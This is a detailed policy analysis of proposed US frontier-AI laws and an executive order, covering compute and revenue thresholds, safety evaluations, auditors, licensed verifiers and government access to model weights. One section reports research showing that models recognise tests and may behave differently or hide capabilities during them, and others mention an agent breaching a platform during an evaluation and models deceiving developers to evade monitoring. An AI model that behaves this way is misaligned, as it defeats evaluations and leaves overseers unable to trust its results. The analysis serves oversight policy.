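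The reporting and registration duties in section 4 of the FRONTIER Act do not cover data centres, and neither do the registry and access provisions of S.5061, so officials have no independent way to check whether every company above the compute threshold has registered. Even the short list under S.5616 would have helped a little, because officials who knew where the largest sites were could have asked the owners which customers were training models there.

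### Three ways of deciding who is covered

S.5616 uses mainly compute to determine which models it covers. A model must exceed 10²⁶ operations, be accessible to Americans, and either be general-purpose or be designed to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The bill omits the executive order's much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a specialised biology model would need as much compute as a general one to be covered. The developer's size and income do not affect coverage.

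The FRONTIER Act uses compute for its lowest tier and adds money for the two higher ones. A company above the compute line is a frontier developer, with duties to publish transparency reports and report safety incidents. To be a "large" frontier developer, and so to register, it must also meet two financial tests over the preceding 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
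|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

To fall within a tier, a company must pass both of that tier's tests, counting its affiliates, and it would repeat the calculation on the first day of every month. Spending counts regardless of how it is accounted for, so a company could not avoid the test by spreading a large cost over several years. As with compute, these amounts are thresholds, not items to report. The public list would show that Example AI had passed the tests for a large developer, but the bill does not require the list to show the company's revenue or which of the two higher tiers it belonged to.

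S.5061 has no compute or financial threshold. It covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance at tasks ..." to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would develop the process for deciding which capabilities meet this standard. The heads of NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and the Secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury, would each choose at least one member. The Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including some from AI companies, and the board would decide by majority vote.

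This is closer to what worries legislators than a count of operations is, but developers would find it harder to apply. The board would design evaluations, but the bill does not require it to classify each model before release, so companies would often have to make the first judgement themselves. NIST would have to establish the registry within 90 days of enactment, while the board need not hold its first meeting until day 120, and the bill sets no deadline for the evaluation process. At least initially, a company might therefore have to decide whether to register a model before anyone had settled how to test it.

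The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which is not one of the registry proposals, uses the cost of training instead. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 to give the Department of Homeland Security power to order shutdowns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes two tests for coverage. The computing needed for training must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud rates, and a company that offers the system to others must have made at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour to rent, Example AI's training would cost about $208 million. But its model would have earned nothing before release, so on this description the bill would not cover it at first, unless the government treated it as a new version of an older product.

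### Three difficult cases

Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI over 36 months and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but had no revenue, would not have to register. Its spending would be three times the amount required of a large developer, but it would fail the revenue test. It would have to register once its revenue passed $50 million over 36 months, an average of about $1.4 million a month. Until then, it would still have to publish a transparency report when it released a model, and to report safety incidents. The June 2026 draft would have left it out entirely because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, that draft required even ordinary frontier developers to have more than $50 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act removed the revenue requirement from the lowest tier.

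A rich parent company could change this result because affiliates' revenue counts. However, the bill describes affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might exclude a parent that owns the laboratory directly, which the sponsors probably do not intend.

The second case is a small company that takes another developer's model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. S.5616 expressly counts anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model as a developer. To release its version, the company would have to run the federal evaluation and notify the Under Secretary, as the original developer did. One reason for this rule is that fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. But the bill also declares that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", and treating a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning like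 a new frontier model could keep small companies out.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear about fine-tuning. The compute for the original run counts towards a model's total, so the modified version would seem to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must have "trained, or initiated the training of," such a model using enough computing power, and the small company used only a tiny fraction of that amount. The bill also refers to changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", which might mean only changes to the developer's own models. The small company could therefore reasonably argue that it owed no transparency report. Under either reading it would not have to register, because it would be far too small to meet the financial tests.

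The third case is a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations that proves very good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Neither S.5616 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover it, however dangerous it was. S.5061 would cover it if its abilities met the standard for a serious risk. That bill could also cover the second case, and might apply to the original developer as well as the company that fine-tuned the model, since a model qualifies if someone "could" modify it to perform dangerous tasks.

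| Case | S.5616 | FRONTIER Act | S.5061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion spent, no revenue, model above 10²⁶ | Evaluation and notice before release | Transparency and incident reports, but no registration | Registration if capable enough |
| Small company fine-tunes another's frontier model | Evaluation and notice before release | Unclear; no registration | Registration if capable enough |
| Dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ | None | None | Registration and NSA access |

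### How a fixed threshold ages

When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in September 2024, 10²⁶ operations was more than developers had used to train almost any existing model. A fixed threshold can become outdated as chips improve and clusters grow, because more companies will cross it, including some whose models are unremarkable by then. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, Example AI's cluster would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 19 days, and a cluster ten times as fast would take less than two. Better training methods also let developers get the same performance from less compute, so a model could have dangerous abilities without reaching the threshold.

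The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the second problem. It reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, which added reinforcement learning to V3, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on tests of reasoning. The results show that a model far below the threshold could compete with one of the strongest systems of its day, although they were the company's own and doing well on mathematics problems does not make a model dangerous. R1 also relied on working through problems at length before answering, and neither bill counts the compute used to answer questions.

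Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the numbers need revision. In its *Comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a California working group on frontier models, the Institute for Law & AI expects that specific values will need updating as the technology advances. It compares thresholds to speed limits. A limit of 65 miles per hour is somewhat arbitrary, since 66 is hardly different, but governments use such limits because they keep a rule narrow and proportionate. The main practical argument for keeping a number in the law is still that a company can calculate its training compute before training starts.

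In their 2024 framework, the senators promised to re-evaluate the threshold regularly. S.5616 would have required the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes in the definition to Congress at least every two years, based on how models could increase chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The Secretary could recommend a lower number, a higher one or a different kind of test, but the definition would not change until Congress passed another law. The June 2026 draft had a similar arrangement, with annual recommendations starting by January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

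The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds without Congress. The bill requires a review at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted", and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. This limit protects smaller companies from an agency that might gradually extend its own reach, and Congress could still lower the thresholds itself. But the limit fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the thresholds as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", and the Under Secretary would have to take algorithmic efficiency into account, even though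 greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

Raising the compute threshold could also have large effects on companies near it. If the Under Secretary raised it to 2 × 10²⁶ and Example AI had no larger model, the company would no longer be a frontier developer. It would also drop out of both higher tiers, which depend on that status, despite its $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in spending.

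These terms come from the July text. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November 2026, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed. S.5061 has its board reassess the evaluations periodically, which avoids relying on a number that becomes outdated. The board could extend coverage to smaller models as they became more capable, but a company planning a model two years ahead could not be sure which tests it would face.

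## Capabilities and safety test results

Training compute can bring a model within a bill's scope, but it is poor evidence of what the model can do. For that, the drafts rely on tests, and there are several different things a developer might report about one. Suppose Example AI worries that its new model could help someone prepare a biological weapon. It could report:

- the capability, for example that the model can guide a person with little training through laboratory work that normally needs an expert;
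- a score, for example that people using the model completed 54 percent of the steps in a written exercise;
- its response, for example a filter that blocks such requests and brings the score down to 33 percent;
- an outsider's judgement, for example an auditor's opinion that the exercise was realistic but the filter is easy to get around.

Officials mostly want to know about the capability, but they have to infer it from scores. A score of 54 percent means little unless they know how people do without the model. They also need to know how hard the testers tried to defeat the filter to judge whether 33 percent is reassuring.

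The 2023 executive order called for red-team results and the company's response to them, but it did not prescribe a test. Under S.5616, the government would have designed one. The FRONTIER Act would leave the tests to developers and have outsiders check their work.

### The government's test in S.5616

Under the U.S. Senate's S.5616, the Under Secretary heading the new review office would have a year from enactment to design the evaluation, working with eight named agencies, including the Department of Energy and the NSA. Setting up the office could take the first 180 days, leaving about six months for the design. The office would need staff with expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry is not on that list, although the evaluation would cover the risk of chemical weapons.

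The Under Secretary would also set a level of baseline risk, meaning how able a person is to create one of the listed threats "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". The evaluation would measure whether a model increases the risk above that level. The bill does not specify how skilled this person is. A model might greatly raise a novice's chances but barely change those of a trained biologist, who can already do far more unaided.

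The baseline leaves out every covered model, including those of competitors, so Example AI could not argue that its model was harmless because a rival's model already gave the same help. Without this rule, each release could raise the baseline for the next one, and attackers could gain a lot of help over time even though no single model appeared to add much. The baseline does include search engines, textbooks and AI models below the compute threshold. If these smaller models became good at this kind of work, the baseline ought to rise, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to update it.

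The developer would run the evaluation itself and send in the results. Suppose the government had chosen the written exercise, tried it on 40 people without a covered model, and found that they completed 30 percent of the steps on average. Example AI then recruits 40 similar people, who average 54 percent with the unfiltered model. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 25 × √(2/40), or about 5.6 points. The 24-point increase is more than four times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With the filter on, the increase is 3 points, which could easily be chance but could also be a real effect that 40 people are too few to detect.

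The bill does not specify how large an increase would matter, or whether developers should test a model with its safeguards on or off. Scores from both kinds of test would be useful, because the evaluation is supposed to measure capabilities, while the rubrics for judging the results include whether the model has "incorporated sufficient safeguards".

These rubrics would be the same for every company, and the Under Secretary would have to send them to Congress within a year of enactment. An official would have to apply them in any review before release, but opening a review would be optional, so the office could receive Example AI's results and never formally grade them. It is also unclear how much detail developers would have to provide. One clause covers "the results of the evaluation" and another covers the developer's "findings" about it, so a few summary figures might be enough. The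 Under Secretary could ask for the underlying records during a review.

The Under Secretary could require developers to use the evaluation to test only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. If Example AI found that its model had tried to deceive the company's engineers, it would not have to mention this in its results unless the behaviour was relevant to one of those five risks.

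### The developer's tests in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework would explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. It would also cover the use of outside testers, protection of the model's weights, incident response and internal governance.

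A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving help with certain weapons beyond what is publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

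Within this definition, the company chooses its own thresholds. Example AI might decide that its model would pose a catastrophic risk only if people using it completed 60 percent of the written exercise. The unfiltered score of 54 percent would then be below the threshold, and the framework might not require a filter. Under S.5616, the same score would be 24 points above the baseline.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have some influence over this choice. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every topic on the bill's list, and would then review them every year. These rules could probably require a company to take account of what people can do without the model, but it is less clear whether they could set the threshold at, say, 40 percent. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives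 expressly allowed regulations on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations", but the July bill omits that phrase. Trahan's office describes the July bill's rulemaking power as "narrow".

A developer could also change its thresholds without anyone's approval, though it would have to publish a justification within 30 days if the change was significant. A company whose new model exceeded the old threshold could therefore raise the threshold and explain why. Readers might find the explanation unconvincing, but the change would be public.

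The results would appear in the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified model. Section 4(d)(1)(H)–(K) calls for information on:

- each assessment of catastrophic risk under the framework;
- the results of each assessment;
- the extent to which the developer used a third party;
- any other steps taken under the framework with respect to the model.

The bill does not require the report to include scores, test questions, the number of attempts, or results from before the developer added safeguards. Example AI might satisfy the second item by stating that its model fell below the company's threshold for biological risk. The Under Secretary could prescribe the format of reports, which might lead to more detail. But the bill calls the contents "summaries" where it requires them to be machine-readable, so its drafters do not seem to have expected full test records.

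Trahan's office says the transparency report covers a model's "capabilities", but the bill has no such heading. Readers would have to infer what the model can do from the risk assessments, which leave out most of its abilities.

There is a larger gap for companies below the large tier. Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report covering assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", but only large developers would need a framework. The laboratory with $3 billion in spending and no revenue would not need one, so it might have no such assessments to report. Its report could look complete but contain nothing about dangerous capabilities.

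Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They would do so at least every three months, unless they agreed on another reasonable schedule with the Under Secretary. The June draft would have set up a channel for such reports but no schedule. Quarterly summaries matter because the transparency report is due only when a model is released. If Example AI finished training its model in December 2026 and began using it to work on the company's own software, the Under Secretary could learn something about the risks before the release in March.

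The bill does not define internal use or list what a quarterly summary must contain. The summary might not cover testing, which can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach happened during an internal evaluation. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's development, but the summary is limited to those "arising from internal use", so a company could argue that an evaluation is part of development and leave it out.

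### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside check. Under the first, every large developer would have to hire an auditor each year to examine whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor would see the company's records, staff and systems, then report on any material departures from the framework and on the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on its findings. The developer would publish a summary and a copy of the report, with some redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

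This audit does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good. If Example AI had promised only to run one easy biology test and had run it, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The House standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. S.5616 has no comparable weighing of benefits. Under the House standard, a model that promised major medical advances could pass with a level of risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. A verifier would have to forecast both the benefits and the risks, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

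To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had verified failed to meet the standard. The July bill, unlike the June draft, makes an exception for a verifier that had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

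At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If Example AI received a report on 1 June, it would have until 15 June to tell the verifier what it would do about any recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps were enough. By 1 July, Example AI would have to send the Under Secretary a response containing this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

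The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The developer could refuse, disclose the verifier's objection and continue. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach to verification, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies close gaps earlier.

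The reports also do not have to coincide with a release. If Example AI's verifier reported in December and June, the model released on 1 March could be on the market for three months before a regular report covered it. The verifier could choose to report sooner, and it would have seven days to send a supplemental report if it determined that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

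In the June draft, one licensed verifier would have done both jobs, checking compliance with the framework and the statute as well as assessing adequacy. The July bill splits the work and sharply reduces the number of companies that need an adequacy assessment:

| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance check | Licensed verifier, twice a year | Independent auditor, once a year |
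| Adequacy check | The same verifier, twice a year | Licensed verifier, at least every six months |
| Companies needing an adequacy check | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Separate finding for each category of catastrophic risk | Required | Not required |

A company with $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending, spread evenly over 36 months, would have had its safeguards assessed twice a year under the June draft but would need only the compliance audit under the July bill. Without a requirement for separate findings, reports could also be less useful, because a verifier might give one overall verdict that hid weak protection against, say, biological weapons.

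The June draft gave large developers a year from enactment to hire a verifier, whether or not enough verifiers existed by then. Under the July bill, the duty would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier that could take on a client, or 90 days after a company became a very large developer, whichever was later. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never start. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

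### Who should design the tests

Officials can compare results reliably when every company uses the same test, but not when Example AI counts completed steps in a laboratory exercise and its rival uses multiple-choice questions. A government test also keeps companies from choosing tests that their models are likely to pass. The government is especially well placed to design tests about weapons, because the details that distinguish a working weapon from a failed one may be classified.

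Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, makes a similar case for government reviews. He argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA information about their safety tests before release, as well as access to the model, so officials could compare developers' results with their own.

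The main objection to a government test is that it can quickly become outdated. S.5616 allows a year to design one and sets no schedule for replacing it, while developers release new models several times a year. Companies would also learn what the test contained and could, deliberately or not, train models to do well on it, so a pass might show only that a model had learned to handle that test. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, objects to writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place", and his organisation praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing one testing method in statute. That argument is weaker against S.5616, which leaves the test's design to an official, but an agency with a limited budget could still be slow to revise it.

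Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can test a model throughout training, change a test as soon as it stops being informative, and study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They also have a conflict of interest, because a bad result can delay a product on which they have spent billions of dollars. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer also sets the threshold for what counts as a bad result.

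The Future of Privacy Forum describes independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review. Verification only partly addresses the conflict of interest in self-assessment, because the developer would choose its verifier from the licensed organisations, and a verifier might fear losing a large client if it was too strict. The threat of losing its licence would discourage leniency, but that may happen only after a model has proved inadequate.

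The case for a common government baseline is strong for weapons risks. What a person can do without AI does not depend on any company's model, so there is little reason for each company to measure it separately. The case is weaker for risks such as loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what to measure and a fixed test might do more harm than good. An agency could set the baseline for weapons and leave the rest to developers and verifiers. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements might allow such a split, but do not require it.

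### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way during the test as afterwards, and there is growing evidence that this is not always true. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group.

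*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave. Models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities.

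Most of this evidence concerns how models choose to behave. There is weaker evidence on whether they hide what they can do, which matters more for a weapons test. Hiding could greatly lower the measured effect. Suppose Example AI's unfiltered model raises people's scores from a baseline of 30 percent to 54 percent when it does not recognise that it is being tested, but gives no useful help when it does. If it recognises the test in three-quarters of cases, the average score would be 0.25 × 54 + 0.75 × 30 = 36 percent. The measured increase would be 6 points, barely more than the standard error, instead of 24.

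S.5616 would be vulnerable to this because every company would use the same evaluation, perhaps for years, and descriptions of it would probably circulate online and end up in training data. The Under Secretary would receive a score of 36 percent and might not open a review. In a review, officials could ask for transcripts and look for signs that the model had recognised the exercise, but transcripts do not always show this. The bill would let the Under Secretary design varied or disguised tests, which would help, but the developer would still run them.

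Example AI's own researchers would be better placed to notice the problem. They could vary the exercise, compare the model's behaviour with how it acts in ordinary use, or interfere with the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Anthropic used the last method on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that suppressing some of these signals made the model misbehave more often in some tests. The FRONTIER Act has no heading for such findings. Example AI could publish the 36 percent result without mentioning any doubts about it, though the bill would forbid the omission if the company knew it conveyed a false impression.

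A licensed verifier could do more than the Under Secretary under S.5616 or a reader of the transparency report, because it would have access to unredacted records and to the systems. It would also have to describe any limits on its ability to assess the developer's framework, so it could state that the test results were unreliable. The annual auditor might not comment on the results' reliability if the framework did not require the company to check it.

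The bill's definition of a critical safety incident also covers some of this behaviour. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Deliberately doing badly on a test for deception would therefore not count, but doing so on a biology exercise might, because that exercise was designed to measure knowledge of biology.

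### Which risks count

The list of risks has changed considerably since the executive order. This table compares the order, including its definition of a dual-use foundation model, with the later proposals:

| Risk | 2023 order | S.5616 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | In the definition only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
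| Help for people carrying out cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Influencing real or virtual events | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Not by name | Not by name |
| Evading human control | In the definition only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Serious crimes by a model without human oversight | No | No | Yes | Yes |

S.5616 added radiological risks to the four in its sponsors' April 2024 framework. It left out self-replication and loss of control, which are harder to test and were more speculative in 2024. The bill provided for a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years, but the Under Secretary could not have added any risks the study found to the mandatory evaluation unless Congress changed the law. Hawley and Blumenthal's S.2938, by contrast, would have had the Department of Energy's testing programme consider loss of control and scheming, as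 well as harm to civil liberties and the labour market.

Both House texts bring back loss of control, which could cover a model that copied itself to computers outside its developer's reach. They differ on cyberattacks. The June draft counted attacks that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight, but its clause on help with weapons did not mention cyber weapons, so a model that wrote destructive software for a human hacker could have fallen outside the definition. The FRONTIER Act adds "cyber weapon" to that clause.

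Influence operations do not appear in S.5616 or either House text. The executive order's phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" could have covered a propaganda campaign. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a campaign would count only if it caused enough deaths, injuries or property damage in one of the three listed ways, for example through fraud by a model acting without oversight, so manipulating an election would not normally qualify.

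The July bill also narrowed the definition by requiring the harm to come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum had noted that the June draft lacked this condition, which is found in the state laws. Under the June draft, a developer might have had to consider a model that stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year, but under the July bill the developer could treat those thefts as separate incidents, each far below $1 billion.

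The July bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Like the S.5616 baseline, this would not let a developer exclude information merely because another company's model gave the same information. But the weapons clause still covers only help that is "not publicly available", and it does not specify whether help counts as publicly available when a rival's model provides it. Example AI could try to use that phrase to leave such help out of its assessments.

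*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's planned revision would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and have it audited. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing most of the work of building their successors. The July text would require a company to assess such work only to the extent that it created one of the listed catastrophic risks.

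## Handing over weights, code and training data

When a developer reports test results, it is describing its own model, even if an auditor has looked through the records. Two Senate bills would make developers give the model itself to government testers, and an executive order of June 2026 invites them to do so. The 2023 order called for information about the ownership and protection of a model's weights, but not for the weights themselves.

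### What officials could check

If officials could only send questions to Example AI's model and read the answers, as customers do, they could still repeat the written biology exercise to check whether people using the filtered model score only 33 percent. They could also try to get around the filter in ways the company had not considered.

With the weights, they could fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as a thief probably would, and then measure what it can do. They could also interfere with the internal signals associated with recognising a test, to help check whether a reassuring score was genuine. Neither is normally possible without the weights.

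The weights reveal much less about how the developer produced them. If Example AI claimed to have removed dangerous virology papers from its training data, officials would need the data, or a reliable record of it, to check the claim. They would also need either one to find out whether the training data included the questions on a safety test.

| Material | What officials could check | What a leak could expose |
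|---|---|---|
| Use of the model through an interface | Scores, and how well the filter works | Little that customers won't soon see |
| Weights and the software to run them | Abilities without safeguards; signs that the model recognises tests | The model itself |
| Training code and architecture | How the company built and trained the model | Methods that competitors could copy |
| Training data | Whether it contains test questions or dangerous material | Personal information, licensed works and the company's choice of sources |

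Weights are small enough to steal easily. At two bytes each, Example AI's 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The full set of weights may be larger, since a model can also have parameters that are not active for every piece of text. The training text takes up far more space, 200 terabytes for 5 × 10¹³ tokens at about four bytes each.

Access also moves much of the work from the developer to the government. An agency would not need a large cluster to run the model, since ten chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each could hold a terabyte of weights, and a few more would provide working space. Finding people would be harder. To repeat the biology exercise, the agency would have to recruit and supervise two groups of 40 people, and it would need specialists to design further tests and interpret the results.

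### What the Energy Department could demand

The U.S. Senate's S.2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the longest list of materials. It applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On request, these developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy whatever materials and information the testing programme needed, which could include:

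- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights or other adjustable parameters;
- its "interface engine or other implementation";
- detailed information about its training, architecture or other aspects.

"Interface engine" is not a standard term, and the drafters may have meant "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. The words "or other implementation" would probably cover that software anyway, and perhaps also a filter that works separately from the weights. The list is not exhaustive, and the Secretary would not have to request everything on it. The only limit is that the programme must need the material, which is a loose limit because the programme would study subjects ranging from sabotage of infrastructure to damage to the labour market.

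The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, but the bill sets no timetable for making or answering requests. Its definition of a developer includes someone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the Secretary might ask Example AI for code and data as soon as it began training in September 2026. The company could reply that the bill covers only a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On that reading, it would not have to hand over anything until about 19 days into the run.

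A developer would have to take part in the testing and supply the materials before deploying a model, but would not have to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found, and the developer could release the model without fixing them. The bill does not require the department to approve a model, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals".

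Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) accepts that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but argues that mandatory disclosure backed by penalties would amount to de facto regulation. This objection has some merit because the bill doesn't limit the number or timing of requests. A Secretary who wanted to delay a release could keep asking for more material, and the developer would have to comply or argue that the programme did not need the material.

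A developer that refused a request, or deployed a system without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. Biometric Update considers this high enough to hurt even the largest companies. Example AI's revenue has averaged about $7.3 million a day over the past 36 months, so the minimum fine would take roughly 14 percent of it. A company might tolerate that for a few weeks to get ahead of a rival, but the actual fine could be higher.

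The bill provides no new money for any of this and sets no rules on how the department would store the materials, who could see them, or when it would return or delete them. Some testing would be classified, which would restrict who could see it, but the programme would also arrange independent third-party assessments where feasible.

### Three weeks at the National Security Agency

Warner's S.5061 is more definite about timing. Under the U.S. Senate's text, Example AI would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to its model by 8 February 2027, at least 21 calendar days before the release on 1 March. Access includes the weights and three kinds of supporting material:

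- configuration files, which hold the settings needed to assemble the model;
- runtimes, the programs that run it;
- software libraries, the ready-made code on which those programs depend.

The drafters joined the items with "or", so a company reading the clause literally might claim it could choose among them. That would defeat the purpose, because software libraries are useless without the weights. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding reads the clause as requiring all four items.

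The list does not include training data or training code, so the NSA could test what the model does but would have trouble checking how the company made it. Configuration files usually reveal some of the architecture, though, such as the number and size of the layers. The list might also leave out Example AI's filter. It covers software "necessary to operate" the model, and a model can operate without a filter. The NSA could then measure the 54 percent without the filter but not the 33 percent with it, which describes the product on sale.

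The bill also does not specify when an update counts as a new model that needs its own 21-day period. Developers often keep adjusting a model until release and update it afterwards, so the weights that customers use in April might differ from those the NSA received in February.

In return, the NSA would share guidance, based on its testing, about security threats to the model and ways foreign actors could use it to attack critical infrastructure, develop weapons or improve their surveillance. The company could ignore this advice and release the model on schedule. King & Spalding calls the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The firm also points out that the bill does not specify what happens if tests are unfinished or results are disputed, or how companies would take part in a classified review.

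The NSA would have to share a secure test-bed with operators of critical infrastructure, companies that make software for them, researchers and other federal agencies. A power company could then find out before release whether a new model could break into its control systems. But more people would have some access to an unreleased model. The bill limits what researchers may publish, to protect classified and proprietary information, but does not specify whether outside users could copy the weights or only send questions to the model. It also directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under the 2023 executive order, which President Trump had revoked 18 months before Warner introduced the bill.

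### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, seven weeks before Warner's bill. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as covered frontier models. A developer could ask the government whether its model qualified and, if it did, give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

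The government would help choose these partners, who would receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get access, which could be well before the public release. If Example AI planned to give its model to banks and hospitals on 1 February 2027, government access could begin on 2 January, more than five weeks before the deadline in S.5061.

An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order does not define access or mention weights. A developer could offer to let officials use the model through an interface, and the agencies would have to negotiate for anything more. The agencies have little formal leverage, because the order bars using its framework section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

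*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the scheme "voluntary in form" but emphasises how much machinery it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. Companies may also have reasons to take part that the order does not mention. A developer that expects the government to intervene anyway, for example, may prefer to let officials see its model early. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance.

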